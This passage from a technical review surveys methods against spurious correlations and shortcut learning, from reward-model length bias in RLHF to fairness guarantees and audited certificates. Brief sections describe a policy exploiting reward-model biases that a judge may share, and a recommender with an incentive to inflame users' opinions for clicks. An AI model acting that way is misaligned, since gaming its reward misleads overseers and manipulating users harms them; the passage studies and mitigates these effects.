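With the outlier penalty, all four policies won more often than they lost, but two of them lost more often than they won when it was removed. On these prompts, restricting how far the policy could move therefore mattered as much as discarding information from the reward model.

Li and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter policies. With the one based on Llama 3.1, the judge preferred DIR's responses to the baseline's 54.3% of the time, and DIR's responses averaged 679 tokens, compared with 754 for the baseline. The average score on the nine benchmarks rose from 62.8 to 66.2. About three-quarters of that gain came from one trivia test, which rose from 32.6 to 55.9, while reading comprehension fell by 4.5 points. Subtracting a fixed amount of reward for each token instead lowered the average to 61.4,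 and InfoRM, without the outlier penalty, left it at 62.8.

One pass over 20,000 prompts is a fairly short test. The researchers also trained only a small set of added weights, which may have limited how far the policy could change. DIR left a length correlation of 0.468, which the policy might have exploited in a longer or less restricted run.

Choosing the best of 64 responses is an even milder test, because it only selects from what the model already writes. On the maths problems, projection reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward within each prompt from 0.076 to 0.007, but accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. For open-ended prompts, Fein and colleagues found a new length direction from similar prompts instead of reusing the one from maths, and projection then improved length-adjusted win rates for four of the five reward models.

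In both reinforcement learning studies, another language model judged the open-ended responses. Miao and colleagues showed GPT-4 each pair twice, reversing the order the second time, which reduces position bias but not a preference for length or a familiar style. If the judge and the reward model share a bias, a policy that exploits that bias will appear to have improved.

Reward-model benchmarks were also a poor guide to how much a policy would change. With Llama 3 8B, InfoRM raised accuracy on RM-Bench by only 0.5 points. Yet on harmlessness prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting policy won 69.2% of comparisons against one trained with the ordinary reward model and no KL penalty, and lost 6.5%. A benchmark contains few of the responses that a policy reaches late in training, so a flaw in the reward model that hardly affects its benchmark score can come to dominate the policy's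 behaviour.

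## What does discarding cost in capability?

Corrections to reward models often made them worse at something else. Discarding information can reduce capability in three ways. The model may have fewer examples to learn from, as it does after subsampling. It may lose information that really did help predict the answer. Removing a feature can also change how the model uses the remaining features, even if the removed feature added no information.

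More training data can't replace discarded information. In the two-clue example, a model without the shortcut scores 90% instead of 95% for as long as the shortcut holds. The loss is harder to measure when a feature is partly legitimate. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) corrects models' scores by subtracting the part that a linear regression on spurious features, such as length, can predict. It treats the corrected results as lower bounds because a longer story may also be better, in which case the subtraction removes real quality.

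### Removing a feature that adds no information

Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, isolated how removing a spurious feature affects a model's use of the remaining features. In their linear model, the target and the spurious feature are different weighted sums of the core features, so removing the spurious feature loses no information. There are fewer training examples than features, so many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. They assume that training picks the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, as gradient descent tends to do in such problems.

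Suppose the target is *y* = 2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂ + 2*z*₃ and the spurious feature is *s* = *z*₁ + 2*z*₂ − 2*z*₃. The only training example has *z*₁ = 1 and zeros elsewhere, so *s* = 1 and *y* = 2. A model without *s* needs a weight of 2 on *z*₁, and the square of that is 4. A model with *s* can put a weight of 1 on *z*₁ and 1 on *s*, for a sum of squares of only 2, so training picks that. On new inputs, the two models predict:

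| *z*₁, *z*₂, *z*₃ | *s* | Right answer | Model with *s* | Model without *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | −1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Neither model could learn about *z*₂ or *z*₃ from an example where both were zero. The model without *s* ignores them, while the model with *s* responds to them indirectly because they affect *s*. That response happens to be right for *z*₂ and wrong for *z*₃, so removing *s* raises the error from 0 to 2 in the second row and lowers it from 4 to 2 in the third. If those inputs come from different groups of people, removing *s* makes the model less accurate for one group and more accurate for the other.

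In general, let *a* and *b* be the parts of the target and the spurious feature that come from directions missing from the training data, and let *w* be the model's weight on the spurious feature. Keeping the feature changes the mean squared error by

*w*²·E[*b*²] − 2*w*·E[*ab*].

Keeping the information helps when this is negative. A developer can't calculate E[*ab*] from the training data, because it depends on directions that the data don't cover.

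Balancing the data doesn't remove the problem. Suppose four training examples cover every combination of a label and a shortcut that are each +1 or −1, so the shortcut matches the label half the time. Each example also has its own core feature, with a size of 0.5 where the shortcut matches and 1 where it doesn't. Fitting an example through a small feature takes a large weight, so using the shortcut shrinks the weights needed for the matching examples more than it increases those needed for the others. The solution with the smallest weights therefore gives the shortcut a weight of 6/11 (about 0.55), even though the shortcut doesn't predict the label. Khani and Liang prove that even with balanced data, removing a spurious feature can raise or lower the error, depending on the core features.

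Removing one spurious feature can also increase the weight on another. If a single training example has a target of 2, and its one active core feature and two spurious features all equal 1, each feature gets a weight of 2/3. Without one of the spurious features, the core feature and the remaining spurious feature each get a weight of 1. In Alavi's theorem, which assumes unlimited data, the remaining weights don't change.

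### Which groups gain and lose

Khani and Liang's experiments used small models and 500 to 1,000 labelled examples, so the sizes of the effects say little about current systems. In one, a network predicted whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick from a photograph and a separate input recording whether the person wore earrings. Accuracy with and without that input, in percent, was:

| Group | Share of people | With earrings input | Without it | Without it, after self-training |
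|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0 | 85.4 | 82.0 | 83.4 |
| Earrings only | 3.4 | 33.3 | 59.1 | 58.7 |
| Lipstick only | 28.8 | 79.6 | 85.2 | 84.8 |
| Both | 15.8 | 95.0 | 84.1 | 85.2 |
| Everyone | 100 | 83.5 | 82.5 | 83.2 |

Average accuracy fell by only one point, but one group gained 26 points and another lost 11. The experiment removed a convenient record of the earrings, but they were still visible in the photographs.

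In another experiment, researchers replaced 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "black", with a placeholder in a toxic-comment detection task. Average accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%, but accuracy became more even across the terms. The gap between the terms with the highest and lowest accuracy shrank from 70.1 points to 28.4 among toxic comments, and from 20.5 to 1.8 among non-toxic ones. Accuracy on toxic comments containing "gay" fell by 40 points, while accuracy on non-toxic comments containing it rose by 19. Some of the loss came from discarding useful information, because the same sentence can be an insult about one group and harmless about another. Some of the apparent loss came from biased labels, such as marking "username is gay" as toxic.

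Self-training is a way to recover some of the lost accuracy:

1. Train a model that uses the spurious feature on the labelled data.
2. Use it to label a large set of unlabelled examples.
3. Train a second model without the spurious feature on both sets.

In the three-feature example, the second model learns the weights 2, 2 and −2 for the core features. It makes the same predictions as the first model without using *s*, but it also repeats the first model's mistake on *z*₃. On the photographs, self-training recovered 0.7 of the lost point while keeping nearly all of the gain for people wearing only earrings. It helped less on the toxic comments, where part of the loss came from discarding information that unlabelled data can't replace.

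In a third test, on pairs of handwritten digits, the accuracy gap between the models with and without the spurious feature shrank as the number of labelled examples grew. This fits the theory, since more examples cover more directions. The effect therefore matters most when fine-tuning a large model on a small dataset.

### The frontier between accuracy and invariance

Invariance is stricter than removing an input, because the representation must not reveal the attribute even through a proxy. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (Zhao, Dan and colleagues, 2022) plots each possible representation *Z* as a point, with the bits it carries about the label *Y* on one axis and the bits it carries about the attribute *A* on the other. The frontier consists of the representations that can't gain information about the label without revealing more about the attribute.

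When the input fully determines both the label and the attribute, and each has two values, the frontier has these ends:

- **Full accuracy:** a representation that keeps everything about the label must carry at least *I*(*A*;*Y*) bits about the attribute.
- **Full invariance:** a representation that reveals nothing about the attribute can keep at most *H*(*Y*) − Δ·*H*(*A*) bits about the label.

*H* is entropy, the number of bits needed to specify a variable, and Δ is the difference in how often the label is "yes" between the two values of the attribute.

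Suppose waterbirds and landbirds are equally common and the background matches the bird 95% of the time. The bird type and the background each have 1 bit of entropy, Δ is 0.9, and *I*(*A*;*Y*) is 0.71 bits. Full invariance to the background leaves at most 0.1 bits of information about the bird type, because the bird itself predicts the background and most of what identifies the bird has to be removed too. Painting over the background removes no information about the bird. If the developer balances the groups first, Δ is zero and full invariance needn't remove any either.

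The frontier is steepest close to full invariance. For numerical labels and attributes with correlation ρ, Zhao and colleagues derive the whole curve. If a representation can explain a share α of the attribute's variance, it can explain at most

(ρ√α + √((1 − ρ²)(1 − α)))²

of the label's variance, for α between 0 and ρ². The limit is exact when the underlying features follow a Gaussian distribution. With a correlation of 0.6, it gives:

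| Attribute variance still explained | Most label variance explained |
|---|---|
| 36% | 100% |
| 27% | 99.1% |
| 18% | 95.8% |
| 9% | 89.0% |
| 0% | 64.0% |

Halving what the representation reveals lowers performance by about 4 points, but removing the last quarter lowers it by 25. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) proves a similar result for separation, a fairness condition that requires predictions to be independent of the attribute among people with the same true label. If the predictor may randomize, each further step towards separation lowers performance by at least as much as the one before, but this needn't hold without randomization.

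The frontier also provides a test for whether a method wastes accuracy. In the two-valued case, Zhao and colleagues compute

*I*(*A*;*Z*)/*I*(*A*;*Y*) + *H*(*Y*|*Z*)/(Δ·*H*(*A*)),

where *H*(*Y*|*Z*) is the information about the label that the representation has lost. If the sum is above 1, a better representation exists. Suppose a method applied to the birds leaves 0.36 bits about the background and loses 0.6 bits about the bird. The sum is 0.5 + 0.67 = 1.17. Choosing at random between the representations at the two ends of the frontier, each half the time, would leave the same 0.36 bits but lose only 0.45. A sum of 1 or less doesn't prove that a method is efficient, because the true frontier may lie beyond the straight line between its ends.

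In *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning*, Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti (2021) calculate a near-optimal trade-off curve for a broad family of encoders, assuming that low-dimensional projections of the data are roughly Gaussian. Developers can use the curve to see how far an existing method falls short at each level of invariance.

### Keeping the data and changing the weights

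Some methods aim to reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut without discarding anything. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which shifts weight during training to the groups with the highest loss, minimizes

max over groups *g* of *R*_g(*f*),

where *R*_g(*f*) is the average loss of model *f* on group *g*. It can also add *C*/√*n*_g to the loss of a group with *n*_g examples, because models tend to generalize worse on small groups. With *C* set to 1, this adds 0.13 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.02 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The method requires group labels for every training example and, like reweighting, strong regularization or early stopping in large networks.

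Last-layer retraining, which Kirichenko and colleagues introduced as deep feature reweighting, is much cheaper. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), apply it as follows:

1. Train a network on all the data in the ordinary way.
2. Remove its last layer and compute the representations of held-out examples with known groups.
3. Fit a linear classifier to a random group-balanced subset of them.
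4. Repeat this ten times with different subsets and average the weights.

On Waterbirds, retraining the last layer raised the worst-group accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 68.8% to 91.1%. Group DRO reached 90.6% without retraining and 90% with it. Across six datasets, no specialized training method beat ordinary training by more than 1 to 2 points when both were followed by last-layer retraining. Ordinary training had therefore learned the core features about as well as group DRO had, but the last layer gave them too little weight. On such datasets, a developer can use all the data to learn features and discard examples only when fitting the last layer.

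This fails if the network has lost a core feature before the last layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) found that this sometimes happens. When they selected features from all layers, worst-group accuracy improved significantly on several benchmarks.

### Comparisons with very few exceptions

Counterfactual augmentation adds examples in which following the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Alavi's edits, described earlier, are one form. Another is counterfactual knowledge distillation, in which a generative model changes each picture just enough to reverse the classifier's answer. A teacher (a person or another model) then judges whether the true class has changed. If the classifier calls a smiling face "not smiling" only because the edit faded a watermark, the developer adds the edited picture to the training data with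 its original label, "smiling".

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared this with other methods on small image datasets. Except for the follicles, each dataset had 800 training pictures, with only eight in each rare group. Every method started from the same ResNet-18 network for a given dataset. One method projected out the shortcut's direction in the representation and fine-tuned the later layers. Another penalized the network's sensitivity to that direction. Worst-group accuracy, in percent, was:

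| Task and shortcut | Uncorrected | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | Projection | Sensitivity penalty | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square's brightness; background | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 | 37.3 | 53.6 | 88.3 |
| Smiling; watermark | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 27.6 | 32.6 | 51.2 |
| Blond hair; gender | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 | 38.8 | 55.8 | 52.1 |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital's colour cast | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 | 62.6 | 68.7 | 45.9 |
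| Follicle stage; follicle size | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

Last-layer retraining did poorly except on the follicles, where it had 372 balanced pictures to learn from instead of 32. It also had to reuse pictures from the network's training set, though it works best with held-out ones. Counterfactuals gave the highest accuracy averaged over the groups in six of the nine dataset versions. But on a second version of the tissue data, they left that average unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%.

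The methods also require different labels:

| Method | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Group DRO | The group of every training and validation example |
| Last-layer retraining | Groups for a balanced set, preferably held out |
| Projection and sensitivity penalty | Labels showing which examples contain the shortcut |
| Counterfactuals | No group labels, but a teacher to judge the edited pictures |

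In this experiment, the teacher that judged four edited pictures for each original was a model trained on balanced data. A developer with a biased dataset wouldn't have such a model, though a person could do the same job. The other methods received perfect group labels. When Delzer and Bender tried to infer the groups automatically, they couldn't get usable labels for four of the nine dataset versions. The validation sets had only two pictures in each rare group, which made them unreliable for choosing any method's settings.

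Bender also helped develop the counterfactual method, so an outside replication would be valuable. Results also vary between studies. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) reports an average group accuracy of 71.9% for last-layer retraining on the tissue data, compared with 63.2% in the 2026 study, although the uncorrected network scored 55.3% in both. A gap of a few points between methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

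Pretraining narrowed the differences between methods. When Bender and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the features of UNI, a large pretrained model for tissue images, average group accuracy was 70.6% without correction, 73.6% with last-layer retraining and 75.2% with counterfactuals. Counterfactuals led by 1.6 points, compared with 6.8 for the network trained from scratch.

A developer can also combine the two approaches. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) repeated examples from rare groups during training. They also split the representation into one part for the diagnosis and one for the shortcut, and penalized dependence between the two. On medical images with strong spurious correlations, the best models used both techniques and did better than those that only repeated examples, with a similar amount of computation.

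### Penalties that increase reliance on a shortcut

A general penalty on large weights requires no labels at all, but it can favour the shortcut. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, studied linear models in which some useful features are mixed with shortcuts and the developer can't tell them apart. Suppose the target is the sum of two core features, and in training a shortcut almost exactly equals that sum. Three sets of weights then fit about equally well:

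| Weights on core features | Weight on shortcut | Sum of absolute weights (L1) | Sum of squared weights (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 and 0 | 1 | **1** | 1 |
| 1/3 and 1/3 | 2/3 | 1.33 | **0.67** |

An L1 penalty leads the model to the second row, where it relies entirely on the shortcut. An L2 penalty leads it to the third, where two-thirds of the prediction depends on the shortcut. With no penalty and enough data, the small differences between the shortcut and the true sum would lead the model to the first row.

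This example contradicts Hong and colleagues' claim that an L2 penalty never increases a shortcut's weight. Their proof shows that weights shrink along certain combinations of features, which doesn't mean that each weight shrinks. In their own simulation of a shortcut correlated with unlabelled core features, L1, L2 and a mixture of the two all increased the model's dependence on the shortcut.

A version that penalized each feature according to its estimated causal effect did work in that simulation, because the researchers had specified that the shortcut's effect was close to zero. Without such information, the result depended on how the features were correlated. On coloured digits, a wide range of penalty strengths reduced reliance on colour. On MultiNLI, penalties strong enough to reduce reliance on negation words also made the model worse at its task.

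## What can these methods guarantee?

Most of the results so far are measurements, and a method that works on one dataset can fail on the next, as the weight penalties did. Some methods also come with proofs. Roughly from strongest to weakest, the guarantees are:

| Guarantee | What it rules out | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact independence | Any use of the named variable by anything computed from the representation alone | Zero mutual information, on the distribution where the model is used |
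| Certified near-independence | A large gap between groups, for any classifier | Test data from the same distribution, and a limit on the best possible adversary |
| Linear erasure | Use of the variable by linear predictors | Only linear steps after the edit |
| No incentive to respond | A need for the best policy to use the variable | A correct causal diagram |
| Audited certificate | A high error rate on the kinds of edit tested | A fair sample of valid edits |

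The minimax result for subsampling is a limit on how fast any algorithm's error can fall. It doesn't show whether a given model uses a shortcut, so it doesn't fit in this list.

### Missing information stays missing

The strongest guarantee rests on the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. Let *A* be the attribute, *Z* the representation and *Ŷ* anything computed from *Z*, such as a prediction. If *Ŷ* depends on *A* only through *Z*, then

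*I*(*A*;*Ŷ*) ≤ *I*(*A*;*Z*).

The proof adds up what *Z* and *Ŷ* together reveal about *A* in two ways:

*I*(*A*;*Z*) + *I*(*A*;*Ŷ*|*Z*) = *I*(*A*;*Ŷ*) + *I*(*A*;*Z*|*Ŷ*).

*Ŷ* adds no information about *A* once *Z* is known, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term can't be negative, so the inequality follows. If *I*(*A*;*Z*) is zero, no larger network or cleverer attacker can recover *A* from *Z*.

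The words "only through *Z*" matter because the guarantee can fail when a model has other information too. Suppose *A* is one bit and *Z* records whether *A* differs from a random bit *K*. *Z* alone is independent of *A*, but anyone who also has *K* can work out *A*. Similarly, a hospital that erases race from its image representations loses the guarantee if the next model also receives the patient's address.

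The guarantee also covers only the variable the developer named. Suppose race and gender are each coded as 0 or 1, independently and with equal probability. A representation that records only whether the two codes match is independent of each variable, but anyone who knows a person's gender can use it to work out their race.

Information about a shortcut can remain even when a linear test finds none. In the two-clue example, the numbers left after linear erasure still carry the full 1 bit about the shortcut. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) measures information relative to a class of predictors, and shows that by this measure computation can create usable information, for instance by decrypting a message. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this doesn't contradict the inequality, because processing can make existing information easier to use without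 adding any.

Erasure can in principle make a representation exactly independent of an attribute. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* assumes that there are finitely many possible representations, that they outnumber the attribute values, and that each occurs with only one attribute value. Under these assumptions, perfect erasure is always possible, and the edited representation can keep at most *H*(*X*|*A*) bits of information about the original representation *X*, where *A* is the attribute.

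If eight words are equally common, four masculine and four feminine, identifying one takes 3 bits. Gender accounts for one of those bits, so a representation that reveals nothing about gender can keep at most 2. Merging the words into four pairs, each with one masculine and one feminine word, reaches that limit. Keeping 2.5 bits would reveal at least 0.5 bits about gender. The limit doesn't depend on what the words mean, so pairing "king" with "actress" satisfies it as well as pairing "king" with "queen".

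### When independence is only approximate

Real representations usually leak a little. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *FARE*, build on a known bound on how much harm the leak can do. For any yes-or-no classifier that uses the representation,

gap in approval rates ≤ 2 × (best adversary's balanced accuracy) − 1,

where balanced accuracy is the average of the adversary's accuracy on the two groups. The bound holds because any classifier with a gap can itself serve as an adversary. Suppose it approves 70% of group A and 50% of group B. Guessing "A" for everyone approved and "B" for everyone else is right for 70% of A and 50% of B, a balanced accuracy of 60%. If no adversary can beat 60%, no classifier can have a gap above 20 points.

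The bound requires the best possible adversary, and a trained network may be weaker. In Elazar and Goldberg's experiment on tweets, the adversary did no better than chance, which would suggest no gap, but the attacker's accuracy of 56.0% means that a gap of 12 points was possible.

FARE avoids the search for an adversary by allowing only a finite number of representations:

1. A decision tree sorts all inputs into *k* cells, and everyone in a cell gets the same representation.
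2. The developer counts how often each group falls into each cell in a sample.
3. Confidence limits on those frequencies allow for sampling error.
4. The best adversary guesses, for each cell, the group more likely to fall into it, so the developer can calculate an upper limit on its accuracy.

The resulting limit holds with high probability for every classifier, and it needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

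*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents FRG, a method that lets the developer choose the largest acceptable gap and the confidence level. FRG trains a representation and an adversary on one part of the data, then measures the adversary's gap on another part. If the upper confidence limit on that gap exceeds the chosen maximum, FRG returns no representation. In tests on three datasets, with 20 runs per setting and a 90% confidence level, FRG stayed within the chosen maximum at least 90% of the time. Several older methods stayed within it on validation data but often exceeded it on test data.

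FRG's proof assumes an optimal adversary, but in practice the adversary is a trained network, which could miss a leak that a better network would find. FARE's certificates don't have this weakness, but in the same experiments they were often several times larger than the gap the researchers wanted to guarantee.

### A guarantee for one distribution

All these results assume that the distribution of inputs will stay the same. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) prove in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that no useful representation can guarantee equal approval rates without that assumption.

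Suppose the representation is a single bit that records whether an applicant has a degree, and half the applicants in each group have one. A lender who approves everyone with a degree approves half of each group. At a new branch, all the applicants from group A have degrees and none from group B do. The same rule now approves everyone in A and nobody in B.

The proof builds such a pool for any classifier that doesn't give everyone the same answer. Such a classifier must give one answer to some people in one group and the opposite answer to some people in the other. A pool of only those people has the largest possible gap.

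This is a worst case, and a small shift does little damage. If the distribution of representations within each group changes by at most ε in total variation distance, each group's approval rate changes by at most ε, so the gap grows by at most 2ε. But a developer needs some evidence that the shift will be small. There is less reason to expect a small shift for a reward model, because training a policy against it changes which responses the policy produces.

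Masking an input gives a different guarantee, which still holds when the distribution changes. If the model never receives the background, swapping it can't change the prediction for any picture. The predictions can still be correlated with the background, because the birds are correlated with it.

### Incentives to respond and to influence

Whether a decision changes when a variable changes is a causal question. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) answer it with diagrams whose arrows show what affects what, including which facts the system observes before it decides. They say a variable has a response incentive when every optimal policy would sometimes decide differently if the variable were different.

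In their example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their high school and gender. The diagram contains two chains:

- race → high school → predicted grade
- high school → quality of education → actual grade

Race is not an input to the system, but it affects which school a student attends, and the school helps predict the grade. The diagram therefore allows a response incentive on race. Gender is an input, but in this diagram it has no connection to grades, so there is no incentive to respond to it.

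A response incentive is possible only if a chain of arrows runs from the variable to the decision through an observation that is still useful when the system has all the others. Hiding a variable therefore removes the incentive only if no other useful observation depends on that variable. In the example, the university would have to hide the high school from the system.

Even then, the guarantee is only that some optimal policy ignores race, and training may find a different one. In Khani and Liang's balanced example, training gave weight to a shortcut that didn't predict the label at all. Race would also still predict grades after the university hid the school, so an unnoticed proxy among the inputs could restore the incentive.

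A system can also have an incentive to influence a variable, which Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive. It is possible exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the reward. For a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks, the chain is:

- posts → user's opinions → clicks

A system can learn to change a user's opinions without observing them. Suppose calm posts get 10 clicks a day, while inflammatory posts get 8 on the first day and 12 a day after that because the user has become angrier. Over ten days, calm posts earn 100 clicks and inflammatory posts earn 116. A system given only the totals will learn to post inflammatory material, so hiding the user's opinions doesn't prevent this.

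Everitt and colleagues suggest cutting the chain on the reward side, by rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. In the example, inflammatory posts would then earn 8 a day, or 80 in total, and calm posts would still earn 100. The prediction must not include the effect of earlier posts, so they suggest training the separate model on how users respond to each post on its own. MONA cuts a similar chain by stopping later rewards from reinforcing earlier actions.

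Even with the incentive removed, the recommended posts may still change the user's opinions as a side effect. The method also requires the developer to know the causal diagram, and it doesn't measure how strong an incentive is. The diagram rules out an incentive if the relevant chain is missing, but if the chain is present, it shows only that an incentive is possible. The theorems cover a single decision or the choice of a single policy.

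### Why data alone can't identify the shortcut

Every guarantee so far requires someone to name the variable to remove. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that an algorithm can't identify that variable from inputs and labels alone.

Their example has two clues, one right 75% of the time and the other right 85% of the time. The data are an equal mixture from two environments, but nothing records which example came from which. Two accounts of the world fit:

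| | Clue 1 in environment 1 | Clue 1 in environment 2 | Clue 2 in environment 1 | Clue 2 in environment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clue 1 is stable | 75% | 75% | 80% | 90% |
| Clue 2 is stable | 80% | 70% | 85% | 85% |

Under both accounts, the two clues are both right in 63.75% of the pooled examples, only clue 1 is right in 11.25%, only clue 2 in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. Because the pooled data are identical, any algorithm that receives only those data must produce the same model under either account. The theorem extends this to a broad class of causal models, each of which has a counterpart that produces the same data but has different stable features.

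Alavi shows how much this can reduce accuracy. In the boat example, the two clues disagree in some photographs, and the core clue gives the right label. A photograph with a hull and no blue is a boat if the hull is the core clue, but not if blue is. Any classifier is therefore right about each of these photographs in exactly one of the two worlds, so its accuracies on this group in the two worlds add up to 100%, and at least one of them is 50% or lower.

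Lin and colleagues tested this with two versions of the coloured digits. In one, the digit's shape was the stable clue, and in the other, its colour was. In the test data, the unstable clue matched the label only 10% of the time. Accuracy, in percent, was:

| Method | Receives environment labels | Shape is stable | Colour is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Learning from a biased model's mistakes | No | 21.2 | 74.2 |
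| Guessing the environments from a biased model | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| ERM on the stable clue alone | Not needed | 72.1 | 85.0 |

The method that guessed the environments did slightly better than IRM in the first version but failed when the roles were reversed. Its success depended on the assumption that its first model would rely on the shortcut. Several of the methods described earlier for finding unlabelled shortcuts make a similar assumption.

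Side information is therefore necessary, though it can be easy to get. Lin and colleagues use facts that often come with the data, such as the time or place of each observation. Their method uses those facts to learn how to divide the examples into environments, choosing the division in which the model's current features look least stable. It then trains the model to use features that remain stable across those environments.

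*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves that even with correct environment labels, the stable features can be impossible to identify if the environments aren't diverse enough. In its linear setting, one sufficient condition for identifying them is that every direction in which the spurious features vary shows up in some difference between environments. If two websites differ in how reliable blue is but have the same watermark pattern, comparing them can't reveal that the watermark is spurious. Good performance on inputs outside the training range also requires support overlap or some other restriction, as described earlier.

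### How many bad edits can a model tolerate?

Valid edits are another form of side information. A developer who replaces the background behind a bird and keeps the label is stating that the background doesn't affect the label. When a generative model makes the edits, the developer usually needs a validator, a program that accepts or rejects each one. Accepting an edit that changed the bird is harmful because the picture then has the wrong label.

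Alavi calculates the tolerable rate of such mistakes in the same linear model that gave the addition rule for masked shortcuts. Suppose a fraction δ of the accepted edits reverse the core clue. If the core clue was right with probability *p*, it is now right with probability

*p*(1 − δ) + (1 − *p*)δ.

The model succeeds on every group as long as the core clue's log-odds still exceed the combined log-odds *R* of the unmasked shortcuts. Solving for δ gives the limit

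δ* = (*p* − σ(*R*)) / (2*p* − 1),

where σ turns log-odds back into a probability. With a core clue that is right 95% of the time and one unmasked shortcut that is right 80% of the time, σ(*R*) is 0.80, and the limit is 0.15/0.90, or about 17%. At that rate, the core clue is right only 80% of the time in the edited data, the same as the shortcut. Other cases are:

| Unmasked shortcuts | Classes | Tolerated rate of bad edits |
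|---|---|---|
| None | Equal | 50% |
| One, right 80% of the time | Equal | 17% |
| Two, each right 80% of the time | Equal | 1% |
| None | 80% to 20% | 17% |
| One, right 80% of the time | 80% to 20% | 1% |

Unequal class sizes lower the limit because the model starts out biased towards the common class. A rare class that makes up 20% of the data lowers the limit as much as an unmasked shortcut that is right 80% of the time.

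In simulations of the linear model, the measured limit was within one percentage point of the formula. Deep networks followed it less closely. On the cats and dogs with all four shortcuts masked, worst-group accuracy fell gradually, from 73.3% with no bad edits to 54.7% when 30% were bad. On Waterbirds with a watermark, masking only the background, it fell from 93.4% with no bad edits to 63.4% when 5% were bad. Alavi had predicted a limit of 10% for that case, assuming classes of equal size. Using the actual share of waterbirds, 21%, lowers the prediction to 3%, which fits the result, but he made that correction after seeing the failure.

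### How one bad edit can ruin a model

The limit above applies when the data are noisy and the model doesn't fit every example. If the data contain no exceptions and training fits them exactly, a single bad edit can be enough.

Suppose the developer has masked the background but not a watermark that appears on every waterbird in training and on no landbird. The validator accepts one edit that pastes a landbird into a picture labelled "waterbird" and leaves the watermark in place. To fit this picture, the model has to call a landbird with a watermark a waterbird. If it ignores the masked background, it must then call every other landbird with a watermark a waterbird too, so its accuracy is zero on the group where the shortcut fails.

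The maximum-margin classifier goes further and gives the bird no weight. If a classifier puts weight *c* on the bird and *s* on the watermark, and both features are the same size, an ordinary waterbird scores *c* + *s* and the bad edit scores −*c* + *s*. The lower of the two scores is *s* − |*c*|. For a weight vector of fixed length, this is largest when *c* is zero.

In a simulation with one bad edit among 1,000 examples, worst-group accuracy fell to zero after 873 training steps, when the model fitted the bad edit. One genuine exception, such as a waterbird without a watermark, is enough to restore some weight on the bird. A penalty on large weights also restores some tolerance of bad edits. Alavi therefore recommends regularization, early stopping and checking a sample of the accepted edits by hand or with a more reliable method.

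### A certificate with an audit

Such a check, or audit, also makes it possible to limit a trained model's error on edited inputs. The argument is simple: a model can be wrong about an edited picture only if it was wrong about the original or changed its answer. Alavi turns this into a certificate for any kind of model. With probability at least 1 − α, the error on valid edits is at most

*ê* + ε₀ + max over *t* of (*ĉ*ₜ + εₜ) / (1 − *d*ₜ).

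The terms are:

- ***ê*** is the model's measured error on ordinary labelled examples.
- ***ĉ*ₜ** is how often its answer changes after an accepted edit of type *t*, such as a new background.
- ***d*ₜ** is an upper confidence limit on the share of accepted edits of that type that are bad, based on the audit.
- **ε₀ and εₜ** allow for sampling error. Each equals √(ln(1/β)/2*n*) for *n* examples, where β is α/3 for ε₀ and α/3 divided by the number of edit types for εₜ.

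Dividing by 1 − *d*ₜ covers the possibility that every change of answer came from a valid edit. The certificate uses the largest result across edit types.

Suppose there are two types of edit, α is 5%, and the developer has 10,000 labelled examples and 10,000 accepted edits of each type. The model's error is 2%, and its answer changes after at most 3% of the edits of either type. The developer audits 50 edits of each type and finds no bad ones, which still leaves an upper limit of 9.1%. The certificate is then

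2.0% + 1.4% + (3.0% + 1.5%)/0.909 = 8.4%.

Auditing 500 edits of each type without finding a bad one would lower this total only to 8.0%, because most of it comes from the other terms.

The certificate was correct in all 20 tests on watermarked bird images, but it was loose, allowing 7.8% to 8.9% when the measured value was 1.6% to 1.8%. Those audits used known correct answers, but a real audit may contain mistakes that the formula doesn't account for. The developer also can't reuse data for the audit if it helped to choose the edits or train the model.

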